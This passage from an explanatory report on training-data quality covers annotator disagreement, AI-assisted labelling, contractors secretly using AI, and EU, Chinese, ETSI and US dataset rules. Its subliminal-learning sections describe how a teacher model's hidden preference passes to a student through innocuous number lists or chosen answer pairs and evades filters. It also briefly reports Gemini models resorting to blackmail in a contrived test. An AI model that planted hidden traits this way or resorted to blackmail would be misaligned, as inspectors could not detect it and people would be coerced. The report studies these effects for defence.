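Giving the model a person's age, gender, race and education helped somewhat in predicting their answers when it had already trained on their other answers, but an arbitrary identification number helped much more. For new people, the four characteristics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gain came mainly from people whose unique combination of characteristics identified them, just as an identification number would. Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on new comments but with annotators whose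 other answers were in the training data, so part of the improvement from group information may have the same cause.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found a similar pattern in data on harmful language. In two of their four datasets, no personal characteristic had a clear effect by itself once they allowed for differences between individual annotators and between texts, but combinations did have effects. In one dataset, hateful words changed the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. Their method is designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, so it could miss small differences.

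In a third dataset, the researchers split 4,309 annotators into two demographically similar halves. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. A panel can therefore match the population's demographics and still produce different results from another panel with the same demographics.

These results are compatible with those from DICES. Suppose women and men differ by 30 percentage points on whether comments with a certain sexist slur are harmful, and such comments make up 2% of a dataset. If they agree on everything else, the overall share of comments they rate harmful differs by only 0.6 points. A study of the average would find almost no gender difference, even though a moderator who handles those comments would see a large one.

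*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that people's moral values and rating habits predict safety labels better than demographic groups do, but are expensive to collect. In the fourth dataset that Maurer and colleagues examined, the clearest predictors were whether annotators minded seeing a comment and whether they wanted it removed. Both questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that the answers explain little about why people disagree.

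### Instructions, item order and screen design

The same person can also give different answers to different versions of a task. In the 2019 dialect experiment, giving annotators information about a tweet's dialect reduced the number of "offensive" labels. Screen design also affects labels. In the experiment that compared five designs of one labelling task, Kern, Eckman, Beck, Kreuter and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on the five sets of labels also made different predictions. In 2024, Beck, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues found that judgements depended on the order in which people saw the tweets.

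Examples in the instructions have a similar effect when annotators write the data themselves. Parmar and colleagues (2022) examined 14 language benchmarks and found that workers often copied patterns from the sample answers. Models did better on items that followed those patterns than on others, so scores partly depended on how the benchmark's makers had written the instructions.

The number of questions also affects how many ratings count as unsafe. DICES counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions in one part of the dataset or any of 24 in the other. If a rater gave a mistaken "yes" 2% of the time on each question independently, 28% of safe conversations would count as unsafe with 16 questions and 38% with 24.

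### Who decides what counts as correct

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang argued in 2020 that people who focus on annotators' personal biases overlook those who give the annotators orders. They had spent several weeks at annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, where clients chose the categories, managers turned these into instructions and checked that workers followed them, and workers had little opportunity to object. On this view, replacing the annotators would change few labels unless the new ones had a say in the rules.

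Two news reports support the point about control by describing decisions that affect labels and that individual workers could not change. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini could no longer skip questions outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. In September 2025, *The Guardian* described raters whose time limit for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Neither report measured the effect on accuracy.

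DICES offers a more direct test. Besides the crowd's ratings, its 350 conversations have a label from in-house safety experts, who also write the rules for raters. The experts and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations:

| Experts | Crowd majority | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | 30% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 4% |

A company that uses the experts' labels as its standard would therefore reject the crowd's judgment on a third of these conversations, however diverse the crowd was. The 350 conversations included many difficult cases, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary use.

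The argument has a limit, because Black and white raters in the same data worked from the same questions and still disagreed sharply about the lynching conversation. Rules leave some decisions to annotators' judgement, and their backgrounds affect those decisions. Annotators have the most influence when nobody tells them what a good answer is, as in PRISM. Clients and managers have the most when they write detailed rules and dismiss workers who depart from them.

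### Political slant

Annotators' politics affect labels, but the direction depends on the text. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about a US election. Ideology was most closely linked to the label "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Most other links between labels and annotators' personal backgrounds were weaker. Republicans labelled posts "hate speech" more often than other political groups did.

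Maurer and colleagues found a different pattern in general social media comments. Among strongly conservative annotators, older people gave lower hate speech ratings than younger people, but among strongly liberal annotators, older people gave higher ratings. They also cite a 2022 study in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic, and posts in African American English as more toxic, than other annotators did. None of these studies had politically neutral correct answers, so they show that groups differ but not which group is biased.

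Many datasets can't be checked for this kind of slant. According to a list in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), DICES records annotators' gender, age, ethnicity and education but not their politics. IndoToxic2024, an Indonesian dataset, even records which presidential candidate annotators voted for.

Training text can also be politically slanted. Feng and colleagues (2023) gave language models extra training on either left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. The models' answers to political questions moved in the corresponding direction, and their detection of hate speech changed depending on which group it targeted. The study did not establish which way an ordinary web collection leans. The BBC and the centre-left *Guardian* are prominent in the open copy of WebText, so a slant there is possible, but their prominence is not a measurement of one.

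Companies can also set a political direction through the instructions they give annotators. *Business Insider* reported in February 2025, citing internal documents, that xAI told its "tutors", who label and write training examples for the chatbot Grok, to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Some workers said the training seemed to favour right-wing views. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has presented Grok as a correction to left-wing bias in other chatbots. *Business Insider* did not measure how much the instructions changed the workers' labels or the finished model.

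A fair test would give annotators from both sides matched statements about left-wing and right-wing figures, with and without the disputed instruction. The method would be the same whichever side a company was accused of favouring. US rules on political neutrality in AI that the government buys make such tests more relevant.

### Cost, small groups and the final choice

Diverse panels are expensive. DICES raters took a median of about two minutes per conversation, so the 104 raters left after quality checks would need about 1,200 hours in total to each rate all 350 conversations. At the £9 an hour that PRISM paid, this would cost about £11,000, compared with £315 for three raters per conversation.

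Most studies need fewer annotators. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) estimate that 20 per item are enough to study polarization reliably, although only DICES had enough raters to test larger panels. Ratings are polarized when they form separate peaks instead of spreading around one. Their measure takes the rise from the lowest point between the peaks to the second peak and divides it by the height of the first. If five people rate a comment 1, two rate it 2 and three rate it 5, the result is (3 − 0) / 5 = 0.6.

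They also linked polarization to ethnicity in three of four datasets and to gender in two. However, their formula implies the opposite of what they say positive and negative results mean. The findings are therefore evidence that the groups' rating patterns differ, but not of which groups are united and which are divided.

Maurer and colleagues suggest spending more on items where annotators' background is likely to matter, such as by asking many women to judge slurs against women. With 10,000 items, using three annotators for most and 20 for a contested tenth would require 47,000 labels, compared with 200,000 if every item had 20. That tenth is hard to identify. If developers looked only for disagreement among the first three annotators, they would miss the sentence in the seven-to-three example 30% of the time, because all three would agree. They would catch more of these cases if they also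 selected items by subject or particular words.

Even large studies can have too few raters from some groups. The lynching example depends on 23 Black and 25 white raters, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 19 points. Homan and colleagues had only ten Indigenous raters. Jury learning does not fill seats from a group with too few annotators, which avoids unreliable predictions but leaves that group without a vote. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a way to model many combinations of annotator group and targeted group together with less computation, but researchers still have to recruit the annotators.

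A platform must keep or remove a comment, and a chatbot must give one reply. Any choice will disappoint many people. In PRISM, even the most popular model was the favourite less than half the time when US participants compared it with three others. Using experts doesn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), qualified psychiatrists failed to agree reliably on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate, and they split by professional approach rather than demographics.

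Developers can avoid some of these choices by letting communities set different rules, or by sending divided cases to a moderator. Where they can't, a jury makes the choice visible, since anyone who sees that the targeted group had three seats can ask why it didn't have seven. But the jury method provides no rule for how many seats are fair, and whoever assigns them has much of the power that Miceli and colleagues found clients and managers held.

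## AI models as annotators and people as their reviewers, from 2023

Large panels of annotators are slow and expensive, so since 2023 many developers and researchers have had AI models label data instead. Llama 3, for example, scored sample pages for FineWeb-Edu's quality filter. People often still review the labels, but seeing the AI's answers can change their own.

### The case for AI annotators

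Using AI models as annotators can save a great deal of time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that crowdworkers took an average of 54 seconds to label a short conversation excerpt. At that speed, having five people label each of a million excerpts would take about 75,000 hours of work. Developers can finish much sooner by running many copies of an AI model at once.

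An AI annotator gets the same instructions every time and doesn't tire. Its answers can still change with the wording of those instructions or the order of the options, according to earlier research that Schroeder and colleagues cite. When a consistent annotator misunderstands a category, it repeats the mistake throughout the dataset.

Evidence on the accuracy of AI annotators has been mixed from the start. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3.5 labelled text better than crowdworkers but not better than trained annotators, while Törnberg reported that GPT-4 outperformed both. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reviews these results and others in which a model's bias clearly affected its labels.

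Newer models match people closely on some tasks. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to classify research ideas, and two of the researchers checked its work on 150 papers. Average kappa between the model and the researchers ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across the three kinds of output. The agreement could be inflated if the researchers saw the model's answers before settling on their own.

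Agreement between experts and models is lower when labels depend on social context. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) cites a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.58 between experts and models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on labels for what tutors were doing in conversations with students. Experts can also disagree with each other about such labels, so the models' mistakes may not explain all of the disagreement.

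### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, an AI model labels every item and a person approves or changes each label. For *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), two annotators who knew chemistry first labelled 166 remarks from tutoring sessions and resolved their disagreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled 230 more, and two people independently confirmed or replaced every label. Reviewers working this way catch obvious errors, but they are more likely to miss a plausible wrong label because they see it before forming their own opinion.

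To save more time, developers can send people only the items on which the AI has low confidence. Suppose a model labels 100,000 posts as harmful or harmless. It is highly confident about 90,000 of them and right on 97% of those, and it is right on 70% of the other 10,000. People review those 10,000 and correct every mistake:

| | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 low-confidence posts | 3,000 | 0 |
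| 90,000 high-confidence posts | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| All posts | 5.7% | 2.7% |

Now suppose the high-confidence posts include 1,000 harmless ones in a dialect, and the model labels 200 of them harmful. The review cuts the overall error rate by more than half, but the error rate for these posts stays at 20% because no reviewer sees them. Reviewing a separate sample of dialect posts would reveal the problem.

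A person can also label first, with an AI checking the result. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the AI's output only after making their initial judgements. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. The AI found some labels that people had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" But if the person and the AI make the same mistake, the expert has no disagreement to review.

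### How AI suggestions changed people's labels

Schroeder and colleagues tested the effect of suggestions on 410 annotators, who made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus".

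One group worked without help. Three others saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a list of tags, one as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one as labels already highlighted on the screen.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
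| GPT-4's labels that at least four chose | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The suggestions did not make annotators faster. They may not have slowed them down either, because the groups that saw suggestions also spent time rating how helpful they were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Their scores on basic comprehension questions did not change significantly, so they were probably still paying attention.

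The annotators' labels moved strongly towards GPT-4's, even when they knew the suggestions came from AI. This could change what a researcher concludes from the data. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts. With the plain list of suggestions, a majority applied it to 19, and the label went from the rarest of the three personal motives for vaccination to joint second.

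The new labels also made the AI models look better. GPT-4's answers had an average F1 score of 47 out of 100 when measured against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, but the same answers scored 79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's list. Llama 3.1's score rose from 44 to 79 when annotators had seen its suggestions. A developer who used reviewed labels as a test set could therefore report a large improvement without changing the model.

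Some of the shift may have improved the labels. With 20 labels to choose from, people working alone probably missed some that applied, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* did. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent set of correct answers, so they could not tell when people were correcting omissions and when they were accepting the model's labels uncritically. They also deliberately chose an ambiguous task, and they note that specialists might be harder to influence than crowdworkers.

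Reviewing can be faster on other tasks. In a small test for *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked an AI's labels for the emotions in 40 pieces of text. When they later labelled text without seeing the AI's answers, they took about 50% longer and agreement was slightly lower. The researchers therefore had them review the AI's labels on another 160. This saved time, but agreement is weak evidence of quality when the annotators have all seen the same answers.

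### More agreement, worse majority votes

Suppose five annotators label posts as harmful or harmless, and each is right 80% of the time when working alone. An AI model is also right 80% of the time. If each annotator accepts its suggestion without checking 60% of the time, and otherwise judges independently, the results are:

| | No suggestions | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator is right | 80% | 80% |
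| Two annotators agree | 68% | 80% |
| Majority of five is right | 94% | 83% |

Each person is as accurate as before and people agree more often, but the majority is wrong almost three times as often. This is because the AI's mistakes have the same effect as a wrong convention that annotators share.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot with a similar finding. When people corrected labels that a program had proposed, the remaining errors were more systematic than those people made working alone, which tended to be random.

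### Which AI errors reviewers correct

Beck and colleagues tested how well people correct AI suggestions. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures from ten tables in company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

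People were right about two thirds of the time. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%, and someone who rejected every one would have scored 57%. The kind of error made a large difference:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

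Reviewers can easily see a mismatch with the table, but they have to apply a rule to catch the last kind of error. Most people missed that error even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. There were only ten tables, so part of the difference may come from how hard particular tables were to read.

Extra reviewers would help catch easy errors but not hard ones. If three people review a figure independently, a majority catches a mistyped digit 91% of the time. A majority catches an error that breaks the definitions 23% of the time, less often than a single reviewer does.

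The experiment also varied the task in three ways, one of which was to require some people to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's suggestion. These people rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also changed fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors.

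Showing people three wrong suggestions at the start, instead of three right ones, did not make them more careful later. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of them had no clear effect either.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the roughly 1,200 annotators who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI and automation were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI. The researchers did not assign people's attitudes, so something else about the sceptics could explain their results. Still, a team that measures reviewers' attitudes could avoid relying only on people who tend to trust the AI.

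### Errors that AI models share

Developers can also have one AI model check another, which is cheaper than hiring reviewers. This works best when the models make different mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's labels matched Llama 3.1's with an F1 score of 62, higher than either model's score against the labels of people who worked alone. The two models may have learned the same conventions and made the same mistakes, but the comparison does not prove this, because random errors in the crowd's labels would also lower the models' scores against people.

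Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of posts as harmful or harmless. If their errors are independent, the second model disagrees with 90% of the first one's mistakes. If instead both mislabel the same 6% of posts, for example because they misread the same dialect, and their other errors are independent, the second model disagrees with only 38% of the first one's mistakes. Thomas and colleagues warn of a related problem, circular validation, in which researchers test an AI system against labels that AI helped produce.

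*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a large replication study, reports that AI labels led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases. As few as 100 human labels protected better against finding an effect that doesn't exist than sophisticated AI-based corrections did. The experiments with suggestions indicate that people supplying those labels should not see the AI's answers first.

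### Contractors who used AI

Developers can't assume that a label from a paid human annotator reflects human judgement. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published in September by the technology site 404 Media, that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies. According to an internal document, OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

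Cox spoke to three of them. One said people used AI "all the time" and that many had been caught. Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. The article gives no figure for how common the practice is and does not measure its effect on OpenAI's models.

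The contractors who check other contractors' work have to spot AI use by eye. They are instructed in an internal document not to use AI detectors, because these are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Warning signs include repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work. These signs are more useful for written comments than for ratings, because a contractor who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and copies its choice leaves no text to examine. Hidden questions with known answers would not expose this contractor either if the chatbot answers them correctly.

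If one annotator in five secretly uses the same AI model, about 10% of three-person panels will include at least two such annotators, enough to decide a majority vote, and the dataset would record the result as a human judgement.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If only a few raters do this, honest raters can outvote them.

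### Subliminal learning

Reviewers can correct a wrong label if they recognise it, but some AI-written data can change a model without containing anything that looks wrong. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
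2. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about owls.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often chooses the owl.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. One proposal is that making the word "owl" more likely also makes certain apparently unrelated numbers more likely, so the teacher uses those numbers more often. Another is that training on the lists shifts the student's internal activity in the same direction that the instruction shifted the teacher's.

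### When a trait passes to another model

The effect is strongest when both models come from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues considered a shared base model necessary for transfer through number lists, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can also pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. But people and AI models can often find faint traces of the trait in such data, so a different process may be responsible.

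The training method matters as well. Full fine-tuning can adjust every number in a model's weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrix *W* unchanged and trains a small correction:

new W = W + B × A

The rank is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction adjusts 8,000. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-1 correction.

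Smaller changes to the model carried over more of the teacher's preference. Feng and colleagues suggest this happens because a restricted student has to find a simple change that fits all the lists, and a liking for cats may be such a change. More varied data also strengthened the transfer. With 500,000 different lists, the preference passed on strongly even with full fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was a poor substitute, except at the lowest ranks, where even a few passes were enough.

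For each setting, the researchers reported results at the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that produced the strongest transfer, so the results show how strong transfer can be more than how strong it usually is. Most studies have tested simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, so they don't establish that a model's bias against a dialect would pass to another model in this way.

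### Transfer through the choice of examples

An AI model can pass on a preference without writing any of the data. In a method called logit-linear selection, it only chooses among existing pairs of answers, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The program scores a pair by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" increases the model's tendency to favour the preferred reply:

w = log(P₁ / R₁) − log(P₀ / R₀)

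*P* and *R* are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected replies, with the instruction (1) and without it (0). Suppose the two replies are equally likely without the instruction, and the preferred one is 1.5 times as likely as the other with it. The score is then log 1.5 − log 1, or about 0.41. The program keeps the pairs with the highest scores, and a student model that trains on them can start writing about owls.

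This matters for curation because a quality filter also chooses among existing texts. But in the owl experiment, researchers deliberately searched for pairs that would pass on a preference, so it does not show that ordinary filters do this by accident.

### What inspectors can do

A person reading the number lists would have no reason to reject them, and a program searching for the word "owl" would find nothing. Filters can also fail on ordinary text. For example, in a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher that prefers the United Kingdom answers everyday requests. A program and an AI judge that knows the target remove answers that hint at it, but the student can still acquire the preference.

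*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a related problem in Google's Gemini. Gemini models sometimes treat the current date as false, and sometimes resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers identified small sets of prompts that seemed to cause each behaviour. Removing these prompts from the training data did not eliminate the behaviour, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with another model's did. The teacher and student models started from different base models, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation. Milder examples elsewhere in the data may have been enough to produce the behaviour.

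Inspectors therefore need to know which model wrote, labelled or selected the data, and which model will train on it. They can also train a test copy of the intended model and compare its behaviour with the original's. Feng and colleagues recommend asking the copy about everyday subjects as well as asking directly about its preferences. When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many of their student models answered "Qwen", their own name, but still mentioned the teacher's animal elsewhere. The test copy should also be trained with the planned settings, because the same data can have a strong effect under some settings and little under others.

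## Laws and standards on dataset quality, from 2023

Developers adopted most of the checks described so far voluntarily. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have also set rules for training data. China's rules for public chatbots and image generators took effect in August 2023, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force a year later.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems. The Act lists some of these by use, such as systems that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The duties cover the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system. The table pairs four duties from the European Commission's *Article 10* page with errors that such an examination could have exposed, although not all of these systems would count as high-risk:

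| Duty | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| State what the data should measure | Medical spending as a measure of illness |
| Examine the data for biases that could cause discrimination | "Offensive" labels on harmless dialect tweets |
| Identify gaps in the data | 22 darker-skinned women among 500 people |
| Consider the place and setting of use | A filter for formal Arabic applied to regional dialects |

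Datasets must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and they must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". The Commission's non-binding summary omits that last phrase, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

Article 10 sets no maximum error rate, sample size or number of reviewers. Developers may meet its requirements by combining several datasets, so a second collection could supply the people missing from the first. European standards bodies are working on more precise methods. The draft standard in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* defines ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Another draft will cover managing bias, according to the *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator.

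### Sensitive data in bias checks

A developer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity. EU data-protection law generally forbids companies from processing data about ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The AI Act adds an exception for finding and correcting bias. Sex and age are not specially protected in this way, so checking for gender or age bias needs no such exception, though ordinary data-protection rules still apply.

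The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate for the purpose, and the developer must record why. The developer must also limit access and reuse, protect people's identities, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

These conditions protect the people in the data but make some checks harder. Once the records are deleted, a developer who updates the system can't repeat the comparison without collecting them again. The ban on access by other parties also appears to rule out giving the records to an outside auditor under this exception.

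### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It left Article 10's main data requirements in place but moved the exception for sensitive data to a new Article 4a. The exception had covered only companies that develop high-risk systems, but it now also covers organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models. It permits but doesn't require checks for bias, such as an authority checking whether software that assesses permit applications disadvantages an ethnic group.

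The EU's data-protection authorities had recommended in January that this use of sensitive data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The adopted text includes the "strictly necessary" condition.

The Omnibus also postponed Article 10, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
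| Article 4a, sensitive data in bias checks | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 10, systems listed by use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, a company that sells hiring software may use sensitive data to look for bias but does not yet have to meet Article 10. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not yet set up supervisory authorities.

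Article 10 applies to high-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring system from 2027 indefinitely, even if nobody has examined its training data for bias under the Act.

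Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers whose systems could foreseeably produce such material need reasonable safeguards, which may include cleaning the training data.

### The public summary of training content

A separate rule, Article 53, requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used for training. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not change this requirement.

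The Commission's template for the summary asks for the main public datasets, the most heavily used web domains and a general description of measures against illegal content. A summary could show that much of the text came from a few news sites, but developers do not have to report error rates, the share of each dialect or what their quality filters removed. Article 53 requires developers to tell the public where the data came from, while the requirement to examine data for bias is in Article 10.

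### China's sampling rules

China's 2023 rules require developers to prevent discrimination when they select training data and when they design and operate a service. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set numerical requirements for such general duties. The Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

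Both documents describe several checks:

1. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the developer assesses it. If more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use the source.
2. The developer checks the collected data again and applies the same 5% limit.
3. Keyword lists, classifiers and human spot checks filter all the data before training.
4. People inspect a sample from each batch of ordinary labels. At least one reviewer must approve every label used to make a model safer, and the same person may not both label and review within a task.

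The 2024 document also sets pass marks for a final check of the whole dataset:

| Method | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 4,000 items | 96% |
| Keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% |

An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The 2025 standard puts its assessment methods in an appendix for reference, but its main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to pass.

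The human sample is important because an automated check can repeat the filter's mistakes. Suppose 3% of a billion documents are unsafe, and a classifier finds half of them and flags nothing else. Once the flagged documents are removed, 15 million unsafe ones remain, about 1.5% of the collection. An automated check using the same classifier would find none of them and report a pass rate of 100%. Human reviewers who recognise every unsafe document would find about 61 in a sample of 4,000. The collection would still pass, but the human sample gives a much more accurate estimate of what the filter missed.

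The listed risks include discriminatory content about ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, plus a category for other kinds. The standard therefore counts an insulting text about women as a failure, but not the absence of texts by women. It does require several sources for each language and type of data, but sets no minimum for any group of people. Like other spot checks, this sampling can miss errors in small groups and cannot show what a filter removed.

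The rules can also create a systemic bias. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated these documents, explains in its introduction to a draft companion standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A developer who follows such a rule will systematically remove one political viewpoint from the training data.

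The 2024 document required that annotators have enough time for each task. The 2025 standard's section on annotators omits this requirement, though a separate standard covers annotation in more detail. CSET also considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### ETSI's trial on census data

The European standards body ETSI has published formulas for measuring data quality. Its technical report *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (May 2026) defines 18 measures. Some concern the data itself, such as accuracy, completeness and duplication, and others concern privacy, labels and bias. The report became more widely known through news coverage in September. It recommends developing a formal specification and is not binding.

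ETSI's researchers tried the measures on two datasets. One contained simulated readings from aircraft engines. The other was the Adult dataset, which developers have long used to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its training portion has 32,561 records from the 1994 US census database. The researchers measured bias with the disparate impact ratio:

ratio = share of protected group with a favourable outcome / share of reference group with that outcome

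In this dataset, 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men were high earners, which gives a ratio of 0.36. People often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Several other scores were nearly perfect:

| Measure | Score | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | Whether cells contained a value |
| Consistency | 100% | Two rules, including that nobody who had never married was a husband or wife |
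| Label quality | 100% | Whether 153 people with large capital gains had the "high earner" label |
| Coverage | 100% | Whether all five racial categories appeared |

The scores are less reassuring than they look. The label check covered fewer than 0.5% of the records and could not detect errors in the rest. The coverage score would be the same if four of the five racial categories contained only one person each.

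ETSI's measure of "representation bias" does not reflect how many women are in the data. Women made up a third of the records. Adding 11,019 women with the same pattern of earnings as those already in the dataset would make the numbers of women and men equal, but the ratio would still be 0.36.

The labels may be correct even when the ratio is low, because men's and women's incomes may really have differed that much. Raising the ratio to 0.8 by changing labels alone would require relabeling nearly 1,500 women as high earners, which would make the data less accurate if the original labels were right. An accurate record of unequal pay can help researchers study inequality but can do harm if a company uses it to decide whom to hire.

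The privacy results also showed that age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some people in the dataset. Researchers need some of these details to compare groups, so deleting them all would protect privacy but prevent the bias check. In *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026), Diego Lopez, chair of the responsible ETSI committee, describes the measures as quantitative evidence of whether a dataset is fit for its purpose. The census trial shows that this evidence depends heavily on the chosen measure and purpose.

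### The US order on political neutrality

The US federal government has relied on purchasing rules rather than a general law on datasets. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers large language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and politically neutral, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

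The order concerns a model's answers and its developer's intentions more than the training dataset. A company can show compliance by disclosing its instructions to the model, its specifications or test results, without publishing its training data. An unintended slant in data collected from the web would not in itself break the ban on deliberate partisanship, though it could make some answers less truthful.

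The order also criticises manipulating how race and sex appear in a model's output. This could discourage companies from rebalancing data between groups, which is one way to meet the EU's requirement to reduce bias. The two rules do not necessarily conflict, since a developer can add missing examples to make a model more accurate for everyone.

### What developers disclose

The largest developers have published too little detail for outsiders to check most of these points. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, named broad types of data source and mentioned deduplication and classification as filtering methods. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mentioned filters for quality, personal information and harmful content. Neither gave removal rates by group, or a sample size and pass mark for human review of the training data. This fits the decline in openness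 that Stranisci and Hardmeier found.

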